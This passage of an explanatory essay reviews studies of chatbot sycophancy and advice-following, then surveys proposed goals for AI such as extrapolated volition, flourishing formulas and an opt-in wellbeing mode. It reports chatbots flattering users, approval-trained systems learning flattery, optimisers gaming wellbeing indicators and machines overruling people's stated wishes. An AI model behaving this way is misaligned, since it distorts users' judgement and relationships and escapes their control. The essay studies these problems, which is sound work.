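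The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. The rates of such agreement ranged from under 0.2 per cent to nearly 48 per cent, so developers can evidently build chatbots that seldom give it.

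Cheng and colleagues also tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75 per cent after a disapproving one.

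People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this trust and willingness to return, since the experiments were too short to show whether habits formed.

The study had no neutral chatbot, so the difference between the groups could come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. In the live conversations, the researchers also heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right to become more confident.

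### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in the United States. All the chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning.

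The table summarises the studies. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated the kinds of support they would want from an AI or from someone close to them | They wanted more understanding (*d* = 0.77) and validation (*d* = 0.64) from people, but about as much practical information from either |
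| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or neutral version | The sycophantic version gave more understanding (*d* = 0.54) and validation (*d* = 0.73), but no more information |
| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then imagined discussing it with a friend, relative or partner | After the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt less need to talk further (*d* = 0.26) |
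| 4 | 1,364 | Used one of the three versions for three weeks, or none | Those with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social interactions than those with the neutral one (*d* = 0.20) |
| 5 | 500 | Tried all three versions and chose one to continue with | 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version |

In the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version or to a group with no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood by it from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. They also came to see it as almost as good a source of personal advice as their friends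 and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than in the neutral group.

Feeling understood by the chatbot did not bring the benefits that often come with feeling understood by people. Participants with the sycophantic version felt no more understood by others and were no humbler about their own opinions than those with the neutral version. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

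These effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and their general mood did not differ. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users, but nobody yet knows whether the effects grow, level off or fade after three weeks.

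One possible explanation for the lower satisfaction is that participants' friends were as good company as before but seemed worse beside a chatbot that always understood. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction. If that explanation is right, the chatbot raised people's standards for their friends, which made them harder to satisfy.

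Ruan and colleagues note that the study mainly reports comparisons between the sycophantic and neutral versions, although it also had a group without a chatbot. The main results therefore show that flattery made a difference, but they don't show that people would have been better off without a chatbot. The difference in social satisfaction is less certain than the main findings because the researchers had planned that measure only as exploratory.

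Another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, is relevant to the experiments about quarrels. After a single conversation, people who used the sycophantic version blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were just as good at seeing that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different, but this result makes it more likely that part of the effect they found came from the disapproving chatbot.

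In the fifth study, people had a short exchange with each version without knowing which was which. Those who chose the sycophantic one mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Almost half the participants chose one of the other versions. Still, training a chatbot on choices like these would make it more sycophantic, even though the three-week study found that sycophancy had no lasting benefit and did slight harm.

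### Advice that people follow, and evidence of benefit

Besides flattery, chatbots give a lot of ordinary advice, and following that advice might improve people's lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Even when the problem was very serious, the figure was 62 per cent.

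Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the groups did not differ, and the improvement in mood from talking about hobbies had disappeared. So a chatbot rewarded for users' mood at the end of a conversation could learn to steer them away from their problems. Based on these results, changing the subject would do no measurable harm on average, but it would be a bad way to treat someone who had mentioned a lump in their breast.

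The study also found that people followed the chatbot's advice slightly more often when it had information about them. Their wellbeing at the follow-up was slightly higher than that of people who got less personal advice, but no higher than in the hobbies group. But personal information can also make advice worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a short profile of the user just before a message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. A chatbot with detailed information about Owen could therefore give him more suitable advice and be less likely to tell him he is wrong.

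People who followed the advice gained more in wellbeing than those who did not, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who followed either kind of advice may have been more ready to make changes. The researchers found little sign of harm. They judged only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone. Symptoms of depression and anxiety worsened about equally often in every group. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether both kinds of conversation were slightly better or worse than no conversation.

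In two studies reported in *When AI Gives Advice*, with 210 participants in total, experts ranked chatbots' answers above the most popular advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. This is good evidence that chatbots' advice often seems sound to people who know the subject, but the studies did not follow anyone who took it.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly. Warm but careless flattery may therefore influence people less than its popularity suggests, although a chatbot trained on approval might learn to give more convincing reasons.

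Evidence about wellbeing is slow and expensive to collect. A company comparing two chatbots would have to follow about 390 users of each for three weeks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in social satisfaction. It could collect as many thumbs-up ratings in a few minutes, which helps to explain why developers have trained on approval even when they wanted to improve people's lives. (See "Proposed targets other than pleasure and present desires" for chatbot modes aimed at longer-term wellbeing.)

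## Proposed targets other than pleasure and present desires

A developer who accepts that approval, pleasure and present desires are poor targets still has to choose another target for the AI. Some writers propose what people would want after reflection, and others propose what psychology suggests people value. Proposals from 2026 favour either a broad measure of flourishing or the kind of help that users choose for themselves.

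### Second-order desires and ideal preferences

People often have desires about their own desires, which philosophers call second-order desires. Muehlhauser and Helm give three examples. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury, but wishes he did. A machine that satisfied only their present first-order desires would give Mary cake and would not help Anthony or Ryan gain the desires they wish they had.

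Muehlhauser and Helm therefore favour ideal preference theories, under which the machine should serve the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had acquired their desires in ways they approve of. Mary might work out these values by comparing her particular wishes with her general policies and revising each in light of the other. Her policy of avoiding sugar gives her a reason to skip the cake, but if it would also mean refusing a slice at her daughter's wedding, she might relax it. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her wishes and policies no longer conflict.

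This target leaves room for moral progress, whereas a machine built around the values of one decade might enforce them for ever. Reflection may also remove contradictions within a person and some disagreements between people. If one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, Muehlhauser and Helm expect their desires to move closer together. (Few believers would accept the premise.)

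They also hope that reflection will make values simpler, since someone who could choose their own preferences might stop wanting ice cream regularly. This is more doubtful, because reflection can also add values. For example, someone who learns to read music may begin to care about things in a symphony that they didn't hear before. And if some goods are irreplaceable, losing one through extrapolation would do as much damage as a programmer forgetting to include it.

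### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already proposed a target of this kind for the first superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

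Yudkowsky describes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and adds further conditions:

- **We were more like the people we wish to be.** Fred plans to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.
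- **We had grown up further together.** The machine would predict how people would develop in one another's company, since nobody grows wise alone in a padded cell.
- **Our wishes agreed.** Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might balance a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.
- **We approved of the method.** The machine would include only those desires that people would want it to include.

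Some of these predictions would be much firmer than others. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but his change of heart about Steve would take longer to explain. The further the machine has to extrapolate, the less it should rely on the result, especially as a reason to do something rather than prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we could not understand, Yudkowsky would have the machine stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, but not fill our lives with it. If the predictions became too chaotic, the machine should call a programmer or shut down.

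After finishing the first version, Yudkowsky decided that this machine should be only a starting point. It would work out what people would want to replace it with, whether another kind of system or nothing. He complains that people who propose a few moral principles for AI never include a way to abandon those principles if they turn out to be wrong. If human psychology has hundreds of drives and the programmers transfer only ten, the machine will ignore the rest.

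Extrapolation removes two difficulties with simpler goals. The programmer does not have to define happiness, and rewiring people to enjoy lying on the ground does not help the machine achieve its goal, as long as it extrapolates from people as they were before it interfered with them.

The programmer still has to define the extrapolation. The values people reach by "knowing more" may depend on the order in which they learn things and the sources they learn from. A girl who grows up on the best arguments for a strict religious life, and meets its critics at forty, may end up with different values from a twin who heard the critics first. The machine would have to choose the order and the sources for every person it simulated. It would therefore need criteria for which changes in values are acceptable, just as a machine that influences real people does, and no real person would be there to object.

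Muehlhauser and Helm list many of the open questions themselves. They ask which method of extrapolation to use, and think that the condition about growing up together is especially vulnerable. They also ask:

- whose values the machine should extrapolate, and how far those values would converge;
- whether a computer could do the calculation at all, and do it without causing unacceptable harm;
- how to build the result into a machine that will keep it while improving itself;
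- how much damage an imperfect extrapolation would do.

Value extrapolation is currently a research programme. Without a method for extrapolating values, a developer could not use it to specify a machine's goal.

### A hidden utility function

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest a concrete first step, based on their view that people might, on reflection, endorse only the values in the brain's goal-directed system. If so, each person may have a fairly consistent "hidden" utility function in that system. People's behaviour obscures this function because habit and other processes also influence what they do.

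Neuroscience could help distinguish what people want from what they do out of habit. Suppose Martin habitually reaches for stale biscuits when he makes tea, and takes one at seven of ten tea breaks. A method published by Nielsen and Jensen in 2004 treats inconsistent choices as random departures from a person's true preferences. A simple version of it would conclude that Martin wants the biscuits, because he usually takes one. Muehlhauser and Helm would instead use neuroscience to predict when habit overrules his goals. If habit overrules them when he is distracted, and he was on the phone all seven times he took a biscuit, the three refusals are better evidence of what he wants.

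Muehlhauser and Helm hope that neuroscience will also help to combine different people's preferences. Arrow's theorem, a result in economics, shows that no way of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem is much less of an obstacle if we also know how strongly each person prefers one option to another, and Muehlhauser and Helm report that the brain does encode this strength. But comparing the strength of different people's preferences raises the same problem of scale as comparing their happiness ratings. If a neuron fires faster in one person's brain than in another's, that does not show that the first person would gain more.

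Later research gives the hidden utility function little support. Robinson and Berridge's 2013 salt experiment made it harder to separate blind habits from sensible goals. Sotala (2016) lists the possibility that the brain has several learning mechanisms as an unsolved problem for his own theory of values. Framing effects are also hard to attribute to habit. People choosing between two programmes against an imaginary disease had no routine to follow, but their answers still changed with the wording. Some inconsistency therefore probably arises while people are thinking about goals.

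The function may still exist, but finding it would not settle whether the machine should obey it. An ambitious lawyer's plans may all concern her next promotion, while her habit of calling her mother on Sundays does her more good. Brain scans might show which system produced each choice, but calling one system the real person and the other a source of error is an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that nobody can learn this kind of assumption from observation alone.

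### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Value learning is the attempt to have machines infer from data what people value. Sotala makes the more basic complaint that its proponents, including those who favour extrapolation, have not said what a human value is. Economists define a preference by what someone would choose, which leaves out why they would choose it, whether they would enjoy it and how their values might change.

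Sotala's own definition borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning. A reward is something good that happens now, while the value of a situation depends on the rewards someone can expect to reach from it. A hungry walker gets no reward from a footpath, but values it if it leads to a café. Sotala suggests that people form concepts that group the situations in which they have received rewards, and that these concepts take on pleasant or unpleasant feelings. In time, people come to value the things these concepts represent for their own sake. A boy whose grandmother fed and comforted him may grow up to care about family meals even when he isn't hungry.

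These feelings depend on context. A shortcut that someone enjoys by day may feel threatening when they are alone at night. Sotala suggests that minds might organise concepts by value, and cites as evidence a game-playing AI that DeepMind built in 2015. Its internal representations of positions in *Space Invaders* were close together when the positions were about equally promising, even if they looked different on screen.

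A machine could use this account in four steps:

1. It finds out what the person experiences as rewarding, including food, emotions, moral intuitions and perhaps needs such as independence.
2. It maps the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them.
3. It uses the map to rank possible outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it predicts how rewarding the person would find that life, and so how they would come to value it.
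4. It evaluates its own actions in the same way. If the person's values would not approve of its rewriting their brain, it must not do so.

Sotala gives more weight to liking than to wanting, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion. A machine that used this weighting would not count a Parkinson's patient's urge to gamble as one of the patient's values. Sotala calls the weighting a preliminary conjecture.

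But feelings can become attached to the wrong things. Sotala describes how someone who fears snakes may start to avoid zoos, then situations where somebody might suggest going to one. A machine that followed the map literally would help the person avoid more and more of their friends. The person may wish to lose the fear, and the map could include that wish as a good feeling about being brave. But Sotala admits that his theory does not fully explain why people act against such wishes.

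The third step also brings back the problem of Nozick's experience machine. An AI that predicted how rewarding someone would find life in the experience machine would rank that life very highly, because the person would feel wonderful there. Only the check in the fourth step, which relies on the person's present values, would prevent the AI from plugging them in.

Sotala accepts that reflection may not lead a person to one final set of values, because the order in which they think about moral dilemmas can affect their conclusions. He sees this as an opportunity for a machine to nudge people towards whichever values would be easiest to satisfy, if their current values allowed it. Such nudging is uncomfortably close to what the companion app did to Rosa. Permission makes a difference, but someone who accepts gentle help with inner conflicts may not expect the machine to settle all of them in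 favour of staying at home.

### Reasoning about final goals

Petersen argues that learning a complicated goal could itself make a machine behave ethically. He starts with a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma, which seems to show that nobody can learn a final goal, meaning something pursued for its own sake. If a machine had a reason to change its final goal, it must have judged that goal by a deeper standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary and it learned nothing.

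Yet people appear to do it. When Scrooge comes to care more about warmth and company than about money, we think he has changed his values for the better. Even if he always wanted to be happy, that goal is too vague to have guided him, so he did more than find a better way to reach it. Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that much of our reasoning fills in the details of vague aims. The standard for doing this well is coherence, or how well a person's goals and beliefs fit together, which is too formal to be a goal itself.

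He finds the same kind of reasoning in a value-learning design by Daniel Dewey, which Bostrom also discusses. The machine considers many possible utility functions and scores each outcome by a weighted average:

expected value = Σ (probability that a utility function is the right one × the value it gives the outcome)

Suppose a machine is helping Joan, who has just retired. It assigns a 60 per cent probability to her mainly valuing company and a 40 per cent probability to her mainly valuing quiet.

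| Plan | Value if she wants company | Value if she wants quiet | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a party every week | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Arrange one visit a month | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Ask her, then choose the better plan | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |

A machine that was certain Joan wanted company would fill her house with guests. A machine that was uncertain would do better by asking her. Uncertainty is an advantage over a fixed objective because it gives the machine a reason to accept correction. But the designers would still have to supply the machine's standard for judging which utility function is right. Petersen calls it a mystery how they could do this, and adds that the full calculation is wildly impractical.

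Petersen uses Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays to get from coherence to ethics. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines such a person, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday arrives she will care about the pain and would cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

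Software can copy itself, so an intelligent machine would find no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals. It would also find that people had built it to carry on some of their own goals. Petersen thinks it would therefore treat its designers' goals as relevant to its own, then do the same with the goals of the people who had shaped the designers, and eventually try to reconcile everyone's goals. He regards this as very close to ethical reasoning and to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

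The backward step is the weakest. A machine has a reason to cooperate with its copies because they share its goal, but this doesn't give it a reason to adopt the goals of people who don't share that goal. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and his argument excludes goals so simple that the machine need not learn them. "Make people happy" may be complicated enough for the argument to apply, but "maximise this reward signal" probably isn't, so the argument gives no protection against a machine filling the universe with tiny programs that store large numbers.

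### Flourishing without a single formula

Laukkonen and colleagues see coherent extrapolated volition as a forerunner of their own proposal, but they don't assume that human flourishing has a coherent end point. They also decline to choose between theories of wellbeing. They include pleasure, satisfied desires and a list of goods, and add perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in developing virtues and exercising human capacities well. They expect these elements of wellbeing to support one another. For instance, patience may help someone finish a novel, which fulfils an ambition and brings pleasure.

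Laukkonen and colleagues point out that what helps a child flourish may not help an adult, and that a good life may include struggle and even suffering. For these reasons, they argue that nobody can turn flourishing into a fixed reward function. They compare the attempt to writing a contract, which can never cover everything that might happen. People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and customs fill the gaps, and Laukkonen and colleagues want institutions to do the same for AI.

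Some of these institutions exist on a small scale. In one project with Anthropic, a demographically representative group of about 1,000 people drafted principles that developers then used to train a language model. Others are only suggestions. For example, a parent might one day buy a set of values for a homeschooling AI from an educational charity, instead of accepting the values the AI's developer chose.

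Laukkonen and colleagues would judge an AI partly by whether it acts as a scaffold or a crutch. A chatbot that writes every difficult email for a shy man may leave him less able to write his own, but if it helps him draft them, he may stop needing it. The group also suggests watching for early signs, such as whether he feels more independent, more capable and closer to other people, because such changes take a long time to measure.

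This approach does not depend on one theory of wellbeing and allows for people's values to change, but it leaves open who decides when communities disagree. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that any choice of values reflects a cultural viewpoint, and that many people will find the result unsatisfactory or even harmful. A market in values could also have the same problem as approval ratings. The sycophantic chatbot was the most popular of the three that Ibrahim and colleagues offered, so packages of values that make an AI flattering might sell well.

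Institutions can restrain AI systems only while those systems are weaker than the institutions. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine many developers, communities and regulators balancing one another. This is a reasonable picture of the present, but it is less useful for dealing with a single machine far more powerful than all of them.

### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues do write flourishing as a formula. They divide it into physical (*PW*), emotional (*EW*), financial (*FW*), relational (*RW*), spiritual (*SW*) and planetary wellbeing (*PLW*). Spiritual wellbeing covers meaning and hope, whether or not a person is religious, and planetary wellbeing covers the health of the natural world. The flourishing of a person *i* is some function of the six:

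*F*<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*(*PW*<sub>*i*</sub>, *EW*<sub>*i*</sub>, *FW*<sub>*i*</sub>, *RW*<sub>*i*</sub>, *SW*<sub>*i*</sub>, *PLW*<sub>*i*</sub>)

For a whole population, they add up everyone's flourishing, with weights that can favour people who are worse off. They also write the total as a weighted sum of the six dimensions:

*F* = *ω*<sub>1</sub>*PW* + *ω*<sub>2</sub>*EW* + *ω*<sub>3</sub>*FW* + *ω*<sub>4</sub>*RW* + *ω*<sub>5</sub>*SW* + *ω*<sub>6</sub>*PLW*

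The weights add up to 1 and represent a society's priorities. Return on Flourishing, their counterpart to a financial return on investment, is the change in flourishing divided by the resources it took:

*RoF* = Δ*F* ÷ *C*

Suppose a call centre spends £500,000 to introduce an AI system, scores each dimension out of 10 and weights them equally (the figures are invented).

| Dimension | Before | After |
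|---|---|---|
| Physical | 6 | 8 |
| Emotional | 6 | 7 |
| Financial | 6 | 9 |
| Relational | 6 | 2 |
| Spiritual | 6 | 6 |
| Planetary | 6 | 6 |
| **Weighted sum (*F*)** | **6.00** | **6.33** |

The flourishing score has risen by 0.33, or about 0.67 per million pounds spent, although the staff now hardly speak to one another. A weighted sum lets more money offset a loss of companionship, as the plain sum did for Ruth's month.

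Ruan and colleagues recognise this danger and deal with it outside the formula. They say that an organisation should normally approve or expand an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The return is positive compared with what would have happened without the system.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No group of people suffers an unacceptable loss.
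- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- The system does at least as well as any feasible alternative.

If the threshold for each dimension were 4, the call centre would fail. In the paper's own hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning. The company cannot use the gains to offset those losses. It has to redesign the system, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or leaving more decisions to the staff, and test it again.

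The formula could instead reflect such losses directly. Ruan and colleagues cite the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests chatbots' answers and uses a geometric mean. This mean is calculated by multiplying the scores and taking a root. For the call centre, it falls from 6 to 5.75 because one very low score lowers the whole result.

Thresholds would prevent the worst outcomes but still allow some trade-offs. A strong optimiser could lower relational wellbeing from 6 to exactly 4 if that helped raise something else. It could also manipulate the suggested indicators, which include divorce rates and sickness absence, by making divorce expensive and dismissing people who fall ill. Ruan and colleagues warn that some of these indicators are ambiguous, since more use of support services might mean that people are struggling or that help has become easier to get.

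Maximising the ratio would create a further problem, because a very cheap improvement can have a very high return even if it is tiny. If a £100 box of fruit raised the call centre's flourishing by 0.001, its return would be 10 per million pounds, or 15 times that of the AI system. A machine told to maximise the ratio might buy only the fruit, although a manager comparing proposals would notice that it achieves almost nothing.

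Ruan and colleagues say that their framework is not "a ready-made universal reward function". They have not calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they want organisations to use it as an aid to decisions. This caution sits awkwardly with another part of the paper, which proposes building flourishing into the objectives of AI systems:

*R* = *αΠ* + *βF*

Here *Π* is profit, engagement or output, and *α* and *β* are weights. They expect *β* to approach 1 as AI makes goods more abundant, so that flourishing becomes the main objective. But flourishing becomes the main objective only if *α* also shrinks. With both weights at 1, a large enough profit could outweigh a loss of flourishing, and the formula does not include the thresholds.

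### A wellbeing mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues make the more limited proposal that each provider of language models offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. The ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result at once. Designers of the wellbeing mode would have to make three choices that are made by default in present training methods.

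| Choice | Ordinary chatbot | Wellbeing mode |
|---|---|---|
| When to judge success | At the end of each reply | Later, by outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals |
| Whose interests count | The current user's | The user's, with limits on harm to others and checks on which groups receive agreement or criticism |
| How the AI relates to the user | It complies unless a safety rule applies | The user picks a role, and the AI may disagree if it gives reasons |

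An AI could act as a concierge who does what the user asks, a collaborator who thinks the problem through with them, or a coach who challenges them. If Imogen wants to send an angry resignation letter, a concierge would improve the wording. A collaborator would ask what she hopes the letter will achieve. A coach might remind her that she had planned to find another job first.

Anderson and colleagues also explain how developers could train such a mode. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a sensible reply each time, and the user may like it each time, but weeks of it can delay an honest look at the relationship. They suggest three kinds of training signal, in order of cost:

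1. Developers could score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty.
2. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and reward replies that improve the prediction.
3. They could compare whole courses of conversation and favour those that leave users with less regret.

The prediction model would help with the credit-assignment problem because it turns a distant outcome into feedback on earlier replies. But Anderson and colleagues point out that somebody still has to specify the outcome.

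A wellbeing mode would narrow the gap between what users like at the time and what helps them later, but it would still have the weaknesses of self-report. Anderson and colleagues propose measuring later outcomes partly with standard questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. A system strongly optimized to reduce regret could help Imogen choose well, or it could persuade her afterwards that she had. Developers would reduce this risk if they first used follow-up surveys only to evaluate the mode, and trained on them once researchers had validated them, as Anderson and colleagues suggest.

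Critics may say that long-term follow-up is too noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that it is difficult, and would collect as little data as possible from volunteers. They add that relying on engagement and retention, as companies now do, also affects people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects.

Anderson and colleagues argue that giving an existing chatbot new instructions and buttons would not be enough, because its training for approval would continue to work against them. They may be right over many updates, but instructions can achieve a good deal. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral and sycophantic chatbots differed only in their instructions.

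### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. All these proposals can be criticized as paternalistic, because they give a machine reasons to do something other than what people ask.

The usual reply is that people can choose this kind of help. Laukkonen and colleagues compare it to hiring a lawyer or doctor, whose clients want good judgement as well as obedience but keep the final decision. Anderson and colleagues add that the AI should explain its disagreement using the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user should always be able to overrule it or change the mode.

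They concede that this does not remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels can still steer people. Labelling one button "Wellbeing" and another "Standard", for example, suggests that the first is the better choice. But an ordinary chatbot also steers people, often towards what they would like to hear, so companies cannot avoid influencing users by leaving their chatbots unchanged. This answers the claim that present systems are neutral, though it does not show that any particular alternative is acceptable.

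The right to overrule the AI also has a drawback. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. If she can overrule it, she gets fast food whenever she insists, so the assistant helps only when she is willing to listen. Following her latest instruction seems right for one meal, but it is harder to be sure when an instruction could ruin someone's life. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may resist what a person says they want.

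Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should not act on a guess about what the friend would want beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at such guesses and too fond of running one another's lives. Yudkowsky thinks a genie needs different rules. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that would warn him his wish was dangerous but grant it if he insisted.

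A machine following coherent extrapolated volition would therefore sometimes overrule what people say they want. Yudkowsky tries to limit this by making the machine more willing to prevent things than to impose them, but preventing people from doing what they want is the most familiar form of paternalism. His other safeguard is that the machine would change its rules or shut down if our extrapolated selves objected to it. But the machine would itself be predicting what those selves want, so it could miss the objection if its predictions were flawed. Imogen can close the app if her coach becomes unbearable, but people living under this machine could leave only if its designers had provided a way out or its predictions had led it to allow one.
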